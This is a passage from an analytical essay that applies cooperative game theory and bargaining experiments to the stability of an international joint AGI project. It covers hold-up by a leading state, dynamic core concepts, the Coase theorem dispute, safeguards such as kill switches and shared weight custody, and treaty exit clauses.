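| L's payoff in the core | 60 to 88 | 95 to 98 |

The split 80, 10, 10 is in the core at signing but not shortly before completion, because by then the leader could get 95 by leaving. The leader and one follower could also secure 97 together by dropping the other follower, compared with 90 under the split.

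The core is non-empty at each date, but no division is in both cores. The leader needs 95 to stay to the end and the followers need 12 to join, for a total of 107, when only 100 is available. If A and B expect to end up with at most 5 between them, they refuse to join and take their 12. The leader then builds alone and gets 60, though it could have had 80 if the followers could have trusted its promise. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes a contribution it can't take back and the other side can then demand better terms.

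### Ways to keep the leader in

One remedy is to pay the followers early. Suppose the leader pays A and B 8 each before the second date, and the three then divide the project's value 96, 2, 2. The totals are still 80, 10, 10. But the leader can't recover the 16 it has paid, so near the end it stays because staying gives it 96 and leaving gives it 95.

The leader should not pay the whole 16 at signing, because A and B could then return to their own programme and end up with 28, compared with 20 in the joint project. Instalments would avoid this if each were due only after the followers had delivered chips or shut down part of their own work. The leader would also have to raise the money before AGI earned anything. In Forethought's plan, the founders instead invest first and collect profits later, so the followers have the most at stake when the leader least needs them.

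Raising the leader's later share is not enough here, because the leader would need at least 95 of the 100 and the two followers together want 12 to join. If the followers could secure only 4 together at signing, the division 96, 2, 2 would be stable at both dates without any early payment.

The remaining remedy is to make leaving less attractive. If a penalty reduced the leader's payoff from leaving by 15, whether it left alone or with one follower, its later solo option would fall to 80 and the original split would survive. A penalty of 7 would be enough for some division to survive, namely 88 for the leader and 12 for the followers. The leader gains from such a penalty, since it gets 60 without one.

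### Transfers recalculated each period

Climate economists met a version of this problem because carbon dioxide accumulates, so a treaty has to last for decades, and a country that gains from it at first may not gain later. An early extension of Chander and Tulkens's transfers to accumulating pollution avoided the problem by assuming that countries negotiate once and are then bound until the end. Germain, Toint and colleagues (1998) dropped that assumption in *Transfers to Sustain Core-Theoretic Cooperation in International Stock Pollutant Control*. In their model, countries decide again in each period whether to cooperate, given the pollution they have inherited.

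Working backwards from the last period gives the transfers. In that period there is no future to consider, so the static rule applies. One period earlier, the countries know that they will cooperate in the last period whatever they do now, so a country that refuses now expects to go only one period without cooperation. The transfers must leave every country at least as well off as it would be if it refused. The same calculation gives the transfers for each earlier period.

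*Transfers to sustain dynamic core-theoretic cooperation in international stock pollutant control* (Germain, Toint and colleagues, 2003) gives conditions under which no coalition gains by leaving in any period. This holds if damage rises linearly with pollution. It also holds with curved damage if each country's total cost after transfers rises with inherited pollution at a constant or increasing rate, and if any coalition that leaves would spend at least as much on cutting emissions as its members would if nobody cooperated that period.

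A model of industrialised countries, China and the rest of the world illustrates the transfers. In the first decade, cooperation without transfers would leave China $12.8 billion worse off (in 1990 dollars) than its fallback. A transfer of $17.3 billion turns this loss into a gain of $4.5 billion. The payment to China shrinks to $9.6 billion by 2105, and after 2060 the rest of the world receives small payments instead of making them. Over the whole period China receives $222 billion, compared with $240 billion under a single binding deal.

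In the two-date example, this method would first give the leader at least 95 near the end, then work out what A and B must receive earlier to make joining worthwhile. But it assumes that a country that defects will cooperate again in the next period, and a leader that leaves with a nearly finished AGI may have no reason to return.

Pollution also differs from AI models in that a departing country can't take it along. *Dynamic Core-Theoretic Cooperation in a Two-Dimensional International Environmental Model* (Germain, Tulkens and Magnus, 2009) comes a little closer to the AGI case by letting each country build up its own capital. In the model's final period, though, inherited capital adds the same amount to a country's payoff inside and outside the treaty, so it doesn't change the surplus from cooperation. In the AGI example, the surplus over the leader's solo option falls from 40 to 5.

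### Leaving at the best moment

*Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games* (Kranich, Perea and Peters, 2005) compares three of the ways game theorists define a core that allows for time. The classical core allows coalitions to leave only at the start, so it would accept the division 80, 10, 10. The strong sequential core allows a coalition to leave at any stage, after which it must stay out. The weak sequential core also requires threats to leave to be credible.

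In *Subgame Perfect Cooperation in an Extensive Game* (2010), Chander and Wooders developed a concept they later named the subgame-perfect core. Players move in sequence, and at each point those who still have decisions to make can form a coalition and leave. The coalition then acts as one player for the rest of the game, and the splitting assumption applies to everyone else. A division is in the core if no coalition could do better by leaving at any point on the way to the highest joint payoff.

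A simple way to test whether such a division exists is to assign each coalition the most it could secure at any of those points and apply the Bondareva-Shapley theorem to the resulting numbers. In one of Chander and Wooders's examples, two players have 19 to share. The first can stop the game immediately, which gives it 8 and the second player 7. If the first player continues, the second can secure 12. The amounts the players can secure at any one moment add up to no more than 19, but their best amounts, 8 and 12, add up to 20, so the core is empty. The AGI example fails in the same way, since the leader can secure 95 at its best moment and the followers can secure 12 at theirs.

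A growing solo option does not always empty the core, however. *The Subgame Perfect Core* (Chander and Wooders, 2016) applies its version of the core to the centipede game, in which two players start with $1 each and take turns. On each turn, a player can stop the game or give up $1 so that the other gains $2. If neither stops, they finish with $100 each. Without an agreement, the first player stops at once because it expects the other to stop at the next opportunity. With an agreement, the only stable division is $99 and $101, which is what each player could secure by stopping at its last turn. These amounts are far more than the players could secure at the start, but the total also grows, from $2 to $200, and is just enough to cover them. An AGI project could survive the leader's progress in the same way if joint work kept adding to v(N) as fast as it added to v(L).

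| | When can a coalition leave? | What happens next? | Does the method cope with a growing solo option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single binding deal | Only at the start | Nobody else can leave later | No, it rules out later exit |
| Germain and colleagues | In any period | The coalition cooperates again in the next period | Only if the leader would want to return |
| Chander and Wooders | At any decision | The coalition stays out | Yes, but it may show that no division is stable |

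Chander and Wooders count what each coalition could get by leaving at its best moment, so theirs is the better test for AGI. But they divide only the final payoff, which leaves out early payments, and they assume that players can make a binding agreement to divide it. A leader with a finished AGI on its own soil might refuse to hand over the followers' shares. This in effect adds a third date, after completion, when going alone could be worth close to 100 to the leader. Followers who fear this would want nearly all of their shares paid in advance.

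Early payments can also change what the followers can do later. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (Lehrer and Scarsini, 2012) studies games in which a coalition's worth depends on how the players divided earlier gains. If A and B secretly spent their 16 on a rival programme worth more than 5 near the end, the core at the second date would be empty, because the leader would still need 95. Paying the followers in something other than money, such as medicines or cheap access to current models, might reduce this risk.

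### Shared custody of data centres and weights

Forethought's plan includes measures meant to reduce what the leading state could gain by acting alone later. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a part, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be used. Forethought says the switches and the encryption are there in case the US tries to take full control after creating AGI.

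Such devices do not have to be perfect. Suppose a leader that tries to seize the project gets 95 if it succeeds and 60 if it fails. It would do better to accept 80 whenever its chance of success is below about 57 percent. In this example, safeguards would be enough if the leader believed they would defeat more than about 43 percent of attempts.

Spreading the data centres would achieve less than it seems to. Forethought wants the project to run training computations perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise be run. If the project's computing power grew in proportion, the American half alone would be 1.5 to five times what a programme would have used without the project. The other half would strengthen the followers, who could seize the machines on their own territory. If the arrangement cut the leader's later option to 80 but let A and B secure 21 as a pair, the core would still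 be empty.

Encryption protects weights best while nobody is using them, because hardware has to decrypt them to run the model. A state with physical control of a data centre could try to extract them at that point. Even without the weights, the leader's engineers would know how they had trained the model and could start again on American machines. A capable AI might also help them find flaws in the locks. The devices are therefore more likely to delay a determined leader than to stop it, but a delay still lowers the value of leaving if it gives the other states time to respond.

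Kill switches work only on data centres that the other states know about and can reach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that early agreements against secrecy could be critical for this reason, and raises the idea of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. A project would give up little by accepting that rule at the start, before anyone had built such a site.

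Another possibility is to build the safeguard into the AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, which sets out how an AI should behave. Forethought similarly wants constraints that would stop the AI from being loyal to any single country. A thief would then have less use for stolen weights, but only until it retrained them. Current training methods also sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, even when nobody is trying to undo it.

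Belfield considers transferring a complete trained model to a licensed company or agency in each member state, which is nearly the opposite of dividing the weights. This would not weaken the leader, but it would give followers a benefit up front. The US government could cut off remote access overnight, as it did with Mythos, but a follower would keep a copy it already held. However, each copy would give spies another target.

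### Would the leader accept them?

In the example, the leader should want to bind itself at signing, because a believable promise raises its payoff from 60 to 80. A leader that is already far ahead has less reason to do so. If its solo option at signing were worth 85, a stable agreement could still give it at most 88, a gain of 3. A 4 percent chance that an accidental or hostile shutdown would destroy the project would lower its expected payoff by more than that. States would therefore have to agree on these devices early, while the leader still has a lot to gain from partners.

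The details of Forethought's plan would also worry an American negotiator. Six of the nine founders could unlock the weights without the US. Requiring the American part as well would fix this and still stop the US from acting alone. If any one founder could use the kill switch, even the smallest could threaten to halt the project unless it received a larger share. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce this danger, but it would also make the switch slower to use and easier for the US to block by winning over a few of them.

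Hardware could enforce some of these rules automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices for AI chips that could verify compliance with an international agreement or enforce its rules, and acknowledges that a global system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse. Enforcement can also make an agreement less stable than verification would. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning a race. If chips only verify compliance, the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a violation. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the enforcement can build a lead while its rival is still unlocking its own chips.

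The model has two major states or blocs, so its implications for a project with one clear leader are limited. Followers that have closed their programmes gain little from being free to respond immediately, because they have little to respond with. For them, stopping the leader matters more than being able to resume the race.

### Clauses on leaving

A treaty could also restrict exit by law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might leave or relax an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China have signed, and that they cannot shut down one another's data centres. States would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. But reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which Finke considers uncertain. A leader's concern for its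 reputation might therefore be weakest when it is about to complete AGI, which is also when it would be most tempted to leave.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. A state could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, and is meant to let the signatories stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up. It would do little for followers in a joint AGI project, because the leader could give notice four months before completion and leave with almost everything, unless the others could use the time to withhold supplies or lock the weights.

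One possible condition for relaxing the cap is that states create a global AI project, with the cap still applying to everyone outside it. This would make the leader's solo option less valuable, because the leader could not legally train a comparable model alone. Finke sees two drawbacks. A successful project could become powerful compared with any single member, so governments might be reluctant to create it. And if the agreement required a particular state to join before the cap could be relaxed, that state could keep the cap in force by staying out. Neither drawback would matter much to a leader that withdrew from the agreement, so the cap reduces the value of the solo option only as far as the exit clause allows.

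None of the treaties in Finke's survey includes conditions for ending it entirely, but most let individual states withdraw. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited US and Soviet missile defences and allowed either state to leave if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The US left in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists or rogue states and how the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. By then the equal it had signed with no longer existed, much as the leader in the two-date example leaves after its partners have given up their alternatives.

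The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter withdrawal clause, which requires twelve months' notice and keeps a state bound if it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, until that conflict is over. An AGI treaty could similarly suspend the right to leave once the decisive training run had begun. This would make it illegal to leave at the most dangerous time, but it would protect the followers only if they could also penalize a state that left.

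## What happens if the core is empty?

If the core is empty, then for any proposed division, some group of states could do better on its own. The states may still keep to an agreement that one group could gain by leaving, or some of them may make a deal without the rest.

### What endless counter-offers would cost

In the game with two dispensable followers, the leader can secure 98 with either follower, followers A and B can secure 5 without the leader, and all three states can secure 100 together. The core is empty because the followers partly duplicate each other. Whenever two states make a deal, the third can offer one of them a better one.

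Suppose the states never stop making such offers. L works with A until B wins L over. B then leaves L to work with A, until L wins A back and the cycle starts again. If the two states in each new deal split the gain from it equally, the payoffs soon settle into a repeating pattern.

| Deal | L | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and A | 93.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 98 |
| L and B | 95.7 | 0 | 2.3 | 98 |
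| A and B | 90 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 95 |
| Average | 93 | 2 | 2 | 97 |

If the three deals last equally long, the leader averages 93 and each follower 2. All three would do better with a lasting division that gave the leader 94 and each follower 3. But the leader and either follower could still gain for a while by leaving that division, because it would give them 97 between them and they could get 98 as a pair.

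### The dispute over the Coase theorem

Coase used this kind of calculation in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981) to defend the Coase theorem. The theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the arrangement worth the most in total, no matter who starts with the rights.

Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen had argued that the Coase theorem can fail with three parties. In their example, two polluting factories, A and B, harm a laundry, C. Alone, A earns $3,000, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000. A and B can earn $15,000 as a pair, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. Total profit is highest, at $40,000, if the laundry pays both factories to close. But the pairs' profits add up to $82,000, more than twice $40,000, so the core is empty and any three-way deal leaves some pair able to earn more on its own. If the law made the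 factories liable for the harm, the core would not be empty. The outcome may therefore depend on who holds the rights, contrary to the theorem.

A rule that no state may build AGI without the leader's consent would also give the AGI game a non-empty core, because the leader would then be in the position of the patent holder described earlier.

Coase accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion. He calculated that endless recontracting would earn the firms $39,000 in total, $1,000 less than a full agreement. Each firm's average depends on the order of the deals and how the firms split each gain, but the averages always add up to less than the full agreement is worth. Some full agreement would therefore leave every firm better off than endless recontracting would.

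This explains why the parties would want to end the cycle, but not why they would avoid starting it. Each may hope the cycle will stop at a deal that suits it. In the AGI game, the leader gets 95.7 while it works with B, more than the 94 it would get from the lasting division. A leader that expects to finish AGI before A and B can regroup has little reason to care about the average.

Coase also thought that a world without bargaining costs was worth studying only as a step towards studying the real one. In 2003 Aivazian and Callen replied that such costs can make the problem worse, because large agreements are harder to negotiate than small ones. Suppose each pair of negotiating states adds a cost of 1. A two-state deal then costs 1, and a three-state deal costs 3 because it involves three pairs. The joint project is now worth 97, while the pairs are worth 97, 97 and 4. The pairs' combined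 worth exceeds twice that of the joint project by 4, compared with 1 without bargaining costs.

The result depends on how costs rise with the number of members. If every deal cost 1 regardless of its size, the joint project would be worth 99 and the pairs 198 in total, so the division 95, 2, 2 would be stable. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) argues that bargaining costs can help. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion about the damage that endless bargaining does to a party's reputation. This kind of cost seems realistic for governments, since one that had already walked out of two AGI agreements would probably struggle to find partners for a third.

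### How far a game is from stability

Coase also proposed a penalty clause. Each factory would pay the laundry $10,000 per period if it reopened, and the laundry would pay $20,000 to any factory it left out of a two-party deal. These penalties are much larger than necessary, since in that example a charge of about $667 on any pair that left would be enough to make some three-way division stable.

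One common measure of a game's instability is the smallest charge on any group that leaves that would make at least one division stable. The divisions that are stable at that charge make up the least core. The other common measure, the cost of stability, is the smallest outside subsidy to the joint project that would make the core non-empty.

In the game with dispensable followers, the worths of the three pairs add up to 1 more than twice the worth of the joint project, so a subsidy of 0.5 to the joint project is just enough to make a stable division possible. The only stable division then gives the leader 95.5 and each follower 2.5. A charge of one third on any departing group also works, because it lowers the three pairs' total worth by 1. The only stable division then gives the leader 95⅓ and each follower 2⅓.

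The table compares this game with three earlier ones. The joint project is worth 100 in each.

| Game | Subsidy needed | Exit charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispensable followers | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Stronger rival bloc | 2 | 1 |
| Three equal states, any two worth 80 | 20 | 13.3 |
| AGI needs 70 units of compute, others split up | 40 | 20 |

With the stronger rival bloc, the leader and the followers earn a total of 102 by working separately, so a subsidy would pay them to form a less valuable project. This objection doesn't apply to the game with dispensable followers, where the joint project is worth more than any alternative. If the joint project were worth $10 trillion, the subsidy would be $50 billion. Outside states that expected a joint project to be safer might pay that on the condition that all three states joined.

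The members could create the exit charge themselves with the deposits described earlier. If each state put in one sixth of a unit, any two that left would together lose a third of a unit. A neutral party would have to hold the deposits, since a leader with a finished AGI might refuse to pay a fine.

In the game with dispensable followers, nobody could tell in practice whether the core was empty. It would be non-empty if the leader could secure 97.5 with either follower, a difference of half a unit, and no government could estimate the value of AGI that precisely. That half unit is still 5 percent of what the three states are bargaining over, because the leader can get 90 without any deal and only the remaining 10 depends on one.

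### Deals that leave a state out

Instead of cycling, the states might settle on a partial coalition of the leader and one follower. The total is then 98, only 2 less than with the joint project, but the excluded follower gets nothing.

The leader and A could plausibly divide the 98 into 95.5 and 2.5. If the leader threatened to replace A with B and give B only 1, A could offer B 2.5 for a joint programme and still keep 2.5. If A threatened to leave with B, the leader could outbid A without losing anything. Each can therefore answer the other's threats, so the deal is in the bargaining set, the solution concept that Watanabe and Muto used for patent licences. Climate economists who predict small treaties also expect cooperation among a few, but because the other countries choose to stay out.

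*Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021) tested a game with an empty core and found that players usually formed partial coalitions. Three players could share 300 points, or any two could share 260 and leave the third with nothing. The computer picked one player at random to propose a deal to one or both of the others. If anyone who received the offer rejected it, another player made the next proposal. The 108 participants played 20 rounds with changing partners. Of the 720 outcomes, 623 were two-player deals, 96 were three-player deals, and one was a failure to agree.

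Half the participants played a version in which every player got an extra 100 points regardless of the outcome. In theory this should not affect how people play, but the share of two-player deals was 95 percent, compared with 78 percent in the basic version. Funaki and colleagues suggest that players felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still get 100. Exclusion also became more common with experience, as two-player deals in the basic version rose from 60 percent in the first five rounds to 94 percent in the last five.

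Funaki and colleagues explain these results by extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set. A stable set is a collection of divisions in which none beats another, and every division outside the collection loses to at least one inside it. One division beats another if some group prefers it and could secure its own part of it. The original definition considers only divisions of the full 300 points. The extended version also includes the two-player deals that pay 130 each, if a three-player agreement takes enough extra effort to offset the additional 40 points. That is a lot of effort for a few clicks in a laboratory, but negotiating with one more government could easily take that much.

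The bargaining procedure may also have mattered. *An experimental Nash program* (2025) finds that looser procedures lead to full agreement more often than fixed ones. Diplomats usually bargain without a computer choosing who speaks next, so they might include everyone more often than these participants did.

### Whether a core makes full agreement likelier

Shinoda and Funaki (2025) tested directly whether a non-empty core helps in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining Experiment*. They divided 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo into groups of three, with a new game in each of ten rounds. All three players together could always earn 120, and a player alone earned nothing. The amounts that pairs could earn varied, so that the core was empty in half the games. Anyone could make an offer at any time within five minutes, and a deal was final once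 everyone in it had accepted.

The margin in the table is the joint worth minus half the sum of the pairs' worths. If the margin is negative, its absolute value is the subsidy needed to make the core non-empty.

| Game | Worths of the three pairs | Margin | Full agreements out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, 100, 90 | −35 | 19 |
| 2 | 120, 100, 70 | −25 | 12 |
| 3 | 120, 100, 50 | −15 | 11 |
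| 4 | 120, 100, 30 | −5 | 14 |
| 5 | 100, 90, 70 | −10 | 26 |
| 6 | 100, 90, 50 | 0 | 31 |
| 7 | 100, 90, 30 | 10 | 31 |
| 8 | 90, 70, 50 | 15 | 63 |
| 9 | 90, 70, 30 | 25 | 51 |
| 10 | 70, 50, 30 | 45 | 109 |

All three players agreed in 82 of 600 cases (14 percent) when the core was empty and in 285 of 600 (48 percent) when it was not. But the difference comes mainly from games well away from the boundary between empty and non-empty cores. In game 5, which has an empty core, 26 groups reached full agreement, compared with 31 in game 6, whose core contains a single division. Only one of those 31 groups chose that division. In the first four games, the strongest pair could earn the full 120 alone, so the third player added nothing. Shinoda and Funaki acknowledge that this may also have discouraged full agreement.

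The AGI game with dispensable followers falls between games 5 and 6. If we subtract the 90 that the leader can get anyway and scale the remaining 10 up to 120, the pairs are worth 96, 96 and 60, and the margin is −6. Students in games 5 and 6 left someone out about three quarters of the time, whether or not the core was empty. Whether the AGI game's core is empty may therefore matter less than how attractive the leader finds a deal with one follower.

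The students also tended to overlook the weakest pair. The strongest player made 265 deals with the weakest one. In 145 of these, the weakest player accepted less than half of what it could have earned with the third player, who was getting nothing. Followers in an AGI game might similarly compete for the leader's favour and forget that they could earn 5 together. The leader could then get 96 or more without anyone upsetting the deal.

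Each round ended when players accepted a deal, so the experiment could not show whether agreements would break down later. Tremewan and Vanberg studied a game in which players could replace one agreement with another. Players often did, usually choosing whichever agreement paid them more immediately, although loyalty sometimes held a coalition together. In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) also found that bargaining depended heavily on whether a core existed.

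### How much the strongest player gets

Even when the core is not empty, players often choose a division outside it. In *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, Murnighan and Roth (1977) had a monopolist bargain with two weaker players, either of whom could help the monopolist earn the full prize. As in the glove game, the core gives everything to the monopolist, but the monopolists averaged about 65 points out of 100.

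That is close to the Shapley value, which gives each player its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. The monopolist completes the winning coalition in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 66⅔. Murnighan and Roth compared six combinations of information and communication. Monopolists got less when the weaker players could send messages or everyone learned how each deal divided the points. Without messages, the monopolists' payoffs rose over time.

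A follow-up study, *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining* (Murnighan and Roth, 1980), varied the number of weaker players. The 250 participants, all male undergraduates, traded imaginary shoes in groups of three to seven. In each group, one player had a right shoe and the others each had a left shoe, and a pair sold for 100 points.

| Group size | Average for the owner of the right shoe, no messages | With messages |
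|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 |

An AGI leader might therefore get more by dealing with many interchangeable followers than with two. Followers can limit this advantage by talking to one another, which governments can easily do.

*Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) gave players more freedom to talk. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich bargained by public chat for five minutes a round. In three of the four versions, no group could earn anything without one big player. All three players together could earn 100, and the big player and one small player together could earn 10, 30 or 90, depending on the version. Students who did better in a computer task at the start were more likely to become the big player.

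The big player averaged about 34 points when a two-player deal was worth 10, 35 when it was worth 30, and 41 when it was worth 90. In the last case, the core gives the big player at least 80, and the nucleolus, the division that leaves the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, gives it 90. Equal splits were the most common outcome in every version. Big players got more than 50 only by leaving out a small player, often in the last seconds, when the excluded player had little time to respond.

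In the fourth version, two players could earn 100 together and the third added nothing. The only division in the core is 50, 50, 0, but the third player received about 20 on average and got something in 48 of 60 rounds. The other two could have kept that money by making a deal without the third.

### From students to states

Equal splits are the finding least likely to carry over to states. The students in Zurich earned about 30 francs each, so giving some of it to a stranger cost them little. Roles also changed from round to round, so a big player could easily imagine being a small one. A government that has spent years building a lead would probably feel more entitled to keep its advantage, and it would have to defend any concession at home. The United States started with about 60 percent of Intelsat in 1964 rather than an equal share.

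The equal splits are also hard to apply to AGI because a player who made no deal in the Waseda, Zurich or shoe-trading experiments earned nothing. None of these experiments tested a leader that could get 90 out of 100 alone. Such a leader would refuse a third of the total, but it might accept an equal split of the remaining 10, which would give it 93⅓ and each follower 3⅓. That division is outside the core, since the leader and one follower could get 98 together instead of 96⅔, but the Zurich students often accepted equal splits that were also outside the core.

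Comparisons between versions of the same game are better evidence than the payoff amounts. Even among students playing for small sums, the big player earned more when it had greater bargaining power, and the monopolist earned less when players could send messages. Full agreement became much more common as the core grew. Governments also face the incentives behind these effects, but the size of the effects could be very different for them.

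Some laboratory conditions make full agreement harder than it would be for states. Three players had only five minutes to agree on a division, and most players faced new partners in each round. When Shinoda and Funaki kept groups together and let them chat, full agreement became more common. Some of those groups discussed strategy for future rounds, as governments do when they link one negotiation to another.

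Other conditions in the experiments make agreement easier. The students knew exactly what every coalition was worth, and the experimenters enforced every accepted deal. Governments would disagree about how much the leader could gain by building AGI alone, and a leader close to completing AGI might break its promises. The experiments can therefore show that people often strike deals when the core is empty, but they provide little evidence that states would keep such deals once the leader needed its partners less.
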